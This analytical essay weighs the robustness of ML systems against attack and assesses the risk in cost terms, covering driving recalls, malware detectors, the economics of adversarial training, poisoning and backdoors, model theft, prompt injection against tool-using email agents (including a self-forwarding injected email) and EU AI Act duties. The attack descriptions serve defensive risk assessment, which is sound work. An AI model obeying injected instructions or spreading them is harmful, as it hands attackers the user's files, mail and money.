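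Jin and Lee argue that the worst failures come from events to which developers wrongly assign almost no probability. Floods and school buses don't fit that description very well, because any American driver could have listed them and the software had some response to both. They were rare per mile driven, which probably made it hard to collect enough examples and easy for good average performance to hide the failures.

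All the cars run much the same software, so a fault in one usually affects all of them. In the flood recall, regulators estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. Human drivers would be less likely to do this because they make different mistakes at different times. But one update can also reach the whole fleet within hours.

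### Does robustness to change protect against attack?

Researchers commonly distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise on their own. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a claim of robustness means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and against what. They note that resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

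The two can come apart because an attacker chooses the conditions. Let w(c) be how often condition c occurs in ordinary use, and e(c) the system's failure rate when it does. Then

failure rate in ordinary use = Σ w(c) × e(c)

failure rate under attack = the largest e(c) among the conditions an attacker can bring about

Suppose one system fails 90% of the time in a condition that occurs once in 10,000 uses, and 1% of the time otherwise. Its failure rate in ordinary use is about 1.01%. A second system fails 5% of the time in all conditions. The first system fails about a fifth as often as the second in ordinary use, but 18 times as often if somebody finds the rare condition and keeps triggering it.

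McFadden and colleagues' experiment on Android malware detectors, described earlier, measured both properties in the same models. Monthly retraining improved detection but barely hindered attackers, while adversarial training before release made attacks harder and did almost nothing for detection.

As the detectors aged, however, they got worse in both respects, possibly because newer apps lie closer to the edge of what a detector has learned, where a smaller change is enough to fool it. A system that is visibly drifting is therefore probably also getting easier to attack, but one that copes well with drift may still be very vulnerable. This is only one experiment on one kind of detector, though, and attackers cause some of even the "natural" change in this field.

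Making a model harder to attack can also make it worse at its ordinary job, as adversarial training did with Gmail's file sorter. Conversely, Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, improves accuracy but leaves some models more vulnerable to attack.

Attackers can exploit ordinary failures once they know about them. Anyone can learn from a recall notice which scenes a car mishandles, and some of those scenes are easy to stage. Attackers are less likely to exploit the clinics' photo rejections, because hardly anyone would benefit from having a stranger referred to an eye specialist.

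## Which attacks weigh most in a risk assessment

An attack success rate is only one part of a risk estimate. Before an attack costs anyone anything, somebody has to try it, it has to reach the model, the model has to fail, the rest of the system has to let the failure through, and harm has to follow. An operator who can put a number on each step can estimate a year's losses as

expected loss = N × r × m × s × h × c

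The expected yearly loss from an attack is N × r × m × s × h × c. N is the number of attempts in the year, r is the share that reach the model, and m is the share of those on which the model fails. The system lets through a share s of these failures, a share h of those do harm, and c is the average cost of a harmful incident. Suppose attackers send a company's email agent 2,000 malicious messages a year. Half get past the spam filter, the model obeys 2% of those, the system allows a quarter of the resulting actions, and 40% of the allowed actions do harm, at an average cost of $10,000. The company should expect two harmful incidents and a loss of $20,000 a year.

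| Step | Evidence that helps to estimate it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker tries | Records of real attacks, decoys, scans of the web, the operator's own logs | Leaves out attempts that nobody noticed |
| The attack reaches the model | Tests on whole products, logs of blocked inputs | Applies to one set-up at one time |
| The model fails | Proofs, laboratory tests, red-team trials | Depends on how many tries the attacker gets |
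| The system lets the failure through | Tests on whole products | Very few trials |
| Harm follows | Incident reports, the operator's accounts | Large losses are rare and often secret |

Time-ordered tests show how much the third step worsens as a model ages. Field studies without an attacker measure how often ordinary errors occur and how much damage they do, which an operator needs for comparison with attacks.

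The share of attacks that succeeds at each step has to be measured among those that got past the previous step. Suppose 90 crude attacks and ten skilled ones arrive. A filter stops 95% of the crude attacks and 20% of the skilled ones. Of those that reach the model, 1% of the crude attacks and 30% of the skilled ones succeed, for a total of about 2.4. An analyst who tested the model on all 100 attacks without the filter would find that 3.9% succeed. Applying that rate to the 12.5 attacks that pass the filter would give an estimate of about 0.5. This is about a fifth of the correct number, because the filter mostly removed attacks that would have failed anyway.

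Errors also multiply. If each of the six factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 729 times too high or too low. Independent errors partly cancel, which leaves a typical error of about 15-fold. Comparing two attacks on the same system is easier because some of the factors, such as the harm from a leaked mailbox, are the same for both.

### When a robust model pays

Raff and colleagues argue that most firms have no immediate need for models trained to resist adversarial attacks. Their argument compares such a model with an ordinary one, using five quantities:

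- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust.
- p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

The ordinary model makes its usual errors on honest inputs and fails on every attack, so its expected cost per prediction is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

The robust model has a higher error rate, 1 − A + z, but makes errors on attacks no more often than on honest inputs:

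cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting one from the other shows that, leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is cheaper when

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is the loss from attacks that the robust model avoids, and the right side is the cost of its additional ordinary errors. With A = 0.95, z = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the condition becomes 0.0009cₐ > 0.04995cₙ, so an adversarial error has to cost about 56 times as much as an ordinary one. If the two cost the same, the condition reduces to z < pA. In the paper's example of equal costs, with 1% of predictions under attack, a robust model needs an accuracy of at least 94.05% to be worth building.

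The next table gives the break-even ratio of cₐ to cₙ for other values, with A still at 0.95.

| Accuracy lost to robustness | 0.01% of predictions are attacks | 0.1% are attacks | 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 556 | 56 | 5.5 |
| 1 point | 106 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 points | 11 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing the performance lost to robustness changes the answer about as much as increasing the frequency of attacks. The evidence on this loss, z, is mixed. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file sorter by two points or by more than nine, depending on the size of the changes the training covered, while Android malware detectors lost hardly any detection performance. A firm with a model like those detectors could reasonably reject the paper's advice without disputing its reasoning.

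Raff and colleagues recommend random audits to set an upper bound on p. If an audit of 1,000 cases finds no attacks, the bound is about 0.3%, and with a five-point loss of accuracy the break-even ratio is at least 18. If a successful attack costs this firm only ten times as much as an ordinary error, the firm can drop the idea without a more precise estimate of p.

Training costs make robustness even harder to justify. Raff and colleagues put the training of a conventional model at $40 to $100,000, and say that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If an ordinary error costs $1 and an adversarial one $100, robustness saves about four cents per prediction with the values in the first example. An extra $1 million of training adds one cent per prediction if the model makes 100 million predictions before it is replaced, and ten cents if it makes 10 million, so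 it is worth the money only in the first case. A firm that retrains every quarter has to pay the extra cost each time.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model works and that attackers gain nothing by targeting the robust model. Blind attacks in particular do not always work. A more realistic version replaces A − z with the difference between the two models' failure rates under attack. If attacks succeed a third of the time against the ordinary model and 10% of the time against the robust one, the break-even ratio in the first example rises from 56 to about 214.

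Treating p as fixed is a bigger problem, since attackers respond to results. A fraudster who finds a gap comes back with more stolen cards, and one who keeps failing may move to another bank. The p a firm measures therefore depends partly on its current defences. A robust model may recover its cost by driving attackers away, but the formula omits this benefit.

A single cₙ also does not distinguish false alarms from missed cases. The formula compares averages, so it is a poor basis for a decision if one bad day could close the company.

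Raff and colleagues seem to have one conclusion backwards, that a robust model helps most when the standard model is least accurate. For a fixed z, their first equation implies the opposite, because an inaccurate robust model would get many of the attacked cases wrong anyway.

### Testing the verdicts

Raff and colleagues then rate each kind of attack by how much the attacker knows. In their table, "inversion" covers both learning about the training data and copying the model.

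| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

A realistic attack has a reasonable chance of working, and a robust model would be an important defence against it. A solvable attack has good remedies that don't require a robust model. An unrealistic attack is unlikely unless the firm has been negligent, and an impractical attack requires so much information that the cost to the attacker would be unreasonable. The ratings apply to an average company and are based on the researchers' judgement of p, z and the costs, not on measurements.

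The researchers support the ratings with eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. They excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist posts. Since real attackers seem to prefer simple methods, this exclusion probably removed many of the most relevant cases. The researchers looked for black-box and grey-box poisoning and found none, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the excluded attack on Tay was a form of poisoning.

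The "realistic" verdict on evasion has held up well. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's photos. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Even in this case, they recommend fingerprints, or registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, rather than a robust model.

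The white-box verdict is based on the assumption that an attacker with full knowledge has already broken in, so it needs an exception for models that anyone can download, such as Gmail's original file sorter. The paper describes a similar case: researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, found text that it associated with harmless files, and added that text to malware. Knowledge may also matter less than the table suggests, because in the re-test of 12 defences, attackers who could see the result of each try did well even when they didn't know which defence they faced.

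Raff and colleagues call poisoning attacks unrealistic because careful experiments often find them ineffective and because firms can control their data. They suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each example and its label to make later changes detectable, and restoring an older copy if something goes wrong. This is good advice for a hospital that labels its own scans, but it doesn't help much if the data is already poisoned when the signing begins.

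Many firms now start from a model that someone else trained on web pages, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that usually no single organisation controls all of that data. A buyer can't inspect a model's weights for a backdoor the way it might inspect open-source code. The paper's argument that an attacker would have to alter a great deal of data is also weaker now that researchers have found that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, though that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish.

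Poisoning what a system stores after training is much easier than poisoning its training data. Companies already plant recommendations in assistants' memories through buttons on their websites, although the harm to each user is probably small. It is therefore still fair to call poisoning unrealistic when a firm trains on data it controls, but not when a system learns from strangers' uploads or keeps notes on what it reads.

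**Inversion and theft.** The proposed solution is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that a model's outputs reveal very little about any one person's record. The US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have used it. It reduces accuracy somewhat. It also works badly for unusual records, so Raff and colleagues suggest merging rare categories into a single "other".

Differential privacy is designed to protect training records, and Raff and colleagues concede that it can only slow theft of the model itself. They argue that such theft makes little sense, because the thief gets a copy no better than the original and could build a model from scratch. To copy a translation service with over 100 languages, a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, with millions of exchanges through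 fraudulent accounts, suggest that some rivals do find copying worthwhile. Exposing records and copying a model are different risks with different victims. Copying matters a great deal to a company that sells a leading model, but hardly at all to most of its customers.

### Where prompt injection belongs

The table has no row for prompt injection. Indirect injection resembles black-box evasion, since the attacker changes an input and needs no access to the model's internals. It is realistic by the paper's definition. But a misled classifier usually makes one wrong decision, while a misled agent can do any harm its tools allow. The operator therefore largely determines cₐ by deciding what the agent may do.

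The choice between an ordinary and a robust model does not apply well to prompt injection, because no available model reliably resists it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompts will trigger that behaviour. They suggest designing systems to limit the damage from injection, on the assumption that it will sometimes work.

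The break-even calculation still works if z becomes the share of tasks that such limits prevent the agent from completing. Suppose the limits stop every injection, and let m again be the share of injections that an unprotected agent obeys. They pay when

cₐpm > cₙz

CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, lowered the two strongest models' task success by 13.4 points in one test. If one task in 1,000 contains an injection and the agent obeys 2% of them, a hijacking has to cost about 6,700 times as much as a failed task to justify using CaMeL. If each failed task wastes $2 of the user's time, that is $13,400. Limits this strict make sense for an agent that pays invoices but seem excessive for one that sorts newsletters. If one task in 50 contained an injection, a hijacking would have to cost only about 335 times as much as a failed task.

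An operator can often do better by applying strict limits only to tasks that need a dangerous tool. The agent then loses flexibility only on those tasks, and an attacker who injects instructions into any other task has no dangerous tool to use.

Injections could also spread. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that makes an agent forward it to everyone in the user's address book. Suppose the user has 200 contacts, 5% of them have an agent that reads the message, and 2% of those agents obey. Each hijacking causes 0.2 more on average, and the outbreak soon dies out. If 30% of contacts had such an agent, each hijacking would cause 1.2 more, and the outbreak would grow until it ran out of new victims or somebody stopped it. The risk to one company would then depend on how many other people use similar agents, which the company's own tests can't measure.

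### Three systems ranked

The following order is a judgement from the evidence so far, since nobody has published measurements of every step for any of these systems.

| System | Weighs most | Comes next | Weighs least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter | Evasion | Poisoning through retraining | Prompt injection |
| Driving system | Evasion with false or staged objects | Tampering with training data or updates | Copying the model |
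| Email agent with tools | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoned memory and documents | Copying the model |

**Fraud filter.** Evasion comes first because the attackers exist, they profit directly, and they learn whether each attempt worked when the payment is accepted or declined. Raff and colleagues name banks as an exception to their general advice for similar reasons. Poisoning comes next because the filter has to learn from recent payments, some of which fraudsters make. A criminal could build a history of small, honest-looking payments from accounts he controls, and nobody would report them as fraud. Copying the filter matters mainly because attackers can test evasion attempts on the copy. Injection could rank higher if the bank adds a language model that reads customers' messages or merchants' descriptions.

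Whether the bank should buy a robust model can depend on how reversible its losses are. Suppose a false alarm costs $3 and a missed fraud $300. The ratio is 100, above the break-even ratio of 56 in the first example, so the robust model saves money. If the bank can recover 60% of the stolen money on average, a missed fraud costs $120, the ratio falls to 40, and the robust model no longer saves money. Raff and colleagues make a related point about loans. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, voluntarily or under a court order, whereas a criminal may already have moved it abroad. Holding large transfers for a few hours could therefore be worth more than a better model.

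For a driving system, ordinary failures should rank above any attack. The recalls over school buses, floods and closed freeways involved no attacker, while the evidence for attacks on production cars comes from researchers. Among attacks, showing the car something false ranks above hiding something real, because a false sign has to fool the car only once. Both should also be compared with cruder methods. Raff and colleagues ask whether each attack has an easier alternative. For example, a vandal who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down.

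Tampering with training data or a software update is much less likely, since the attacker would have to compromise the developer's supply chain. It still ranks second because one success could affect thousands of cars at once, and the harm from a crash can't be undone. On expected loss alone, it might rank lower. The car's permissions also matter, since a false speed limit is much more dangerous in a car that acts on signs by itself.

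**Email agent with tools.** Anyone who knows the agent's address can send text to the model, so the second step of the chain takes almost no effort. Injection, including forged data such as a false sender, therefore ranks first, but how much it matters depends on what the agent can do without approval.

| What the agent can do without asking | Worst likely result of one hijacking | Can the user undo it? |
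|---|---|---|
| Summarise messages | A false summary | Yes, by reading the original |
| Move or delete messages | A missed deadline | Usually, if the user notices in time |
| Send messages | Private files reach a stranger | No |
| Make payments | Money reaches a thief | Rarely |

For an agent that only summarises, poisoned memory may weigh more than injection, because a false note in memory can distort summaries for months, while a single false summary affects one message. Once the agent can send mail or make payments, injection weighs most again, because a single injection can do lasting damage. An approval step helps only if users can tell what they are approving, and the tests on coding and browser agents cast doubt on whether they can.

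Jailbreaks matter little for a private assistant, because the user would mostly be attacking himself. They matter more to the company that supplies the model, because criminals can use a jailbroken agent against people who have no AI system. A risk assessment has to specify whose losses it counts, because otherwise two careful analysts could rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

### What regulators and auditors ask for

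Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The systems must also be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, as the law firm Lewis Silkin highlights. Providers must have measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, according to the wording reproduced by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya.

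Prompt injection isn't on the list, although the general duty about outsiders seems broad enough to cover it. Many email agents may not count as high-risk at all, which is a more basic gap. The Act's high-risk areas include healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement, and an assistant that sorts an office inbox doesn't obviously belong to any of them.

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028 (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*). Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them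 could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no metrics, parameters or thresholds. The EU left those details to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025, the standards were already late, and the only robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between the Act's legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

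Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both medical scanners and school grading. A fixed limit on pixel changes, for example, would not apply to a system that reads text. But if the law doesn't specify an attacker or a number of attempts, a provider could test against an old list of attacks and report an attack success rate near zero. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist has yes-or-no questions on whether a provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness test reports, so a weak test would get the same "yes" as a strong one.

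NIST's guidance is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use, and they deliberately leave aside how it should decide whether to deploy a system. They do say that people who propose a defence should try to break it themselves and report its effects on accuracy and other qualities together. They also say that organisations may need safeguards beyond adversarial testing when they rely on a model for high-stakes work.

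Owotogbe and colleagues give the most detailed list, a research proposal of 44 requirements for robustness audits that has no legal force. Under the proposal, an audit should state its claim precisely, including the system's boundary, the kinds of disturbance and anything left out. It should also involve an independent reviewer, record the trade-offs with accuracy and cost, and be repeated when the data, the model or the attacks change. The researchers drew 43 of the requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. Only 8% of those invited responded, and nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit.

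The researchers added the 44th requirement, on outside models, data and services, after two practitioners raised the issue. It says auditors should identify these, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. This matters for any firm that rents its model. However, each audit sets its own thresholds, and none of the 44 requirements explicitly covers how many attempts the attackers had or how often real attackers are likely to try, so an audit could meet them all without addressing the first step of the chain.
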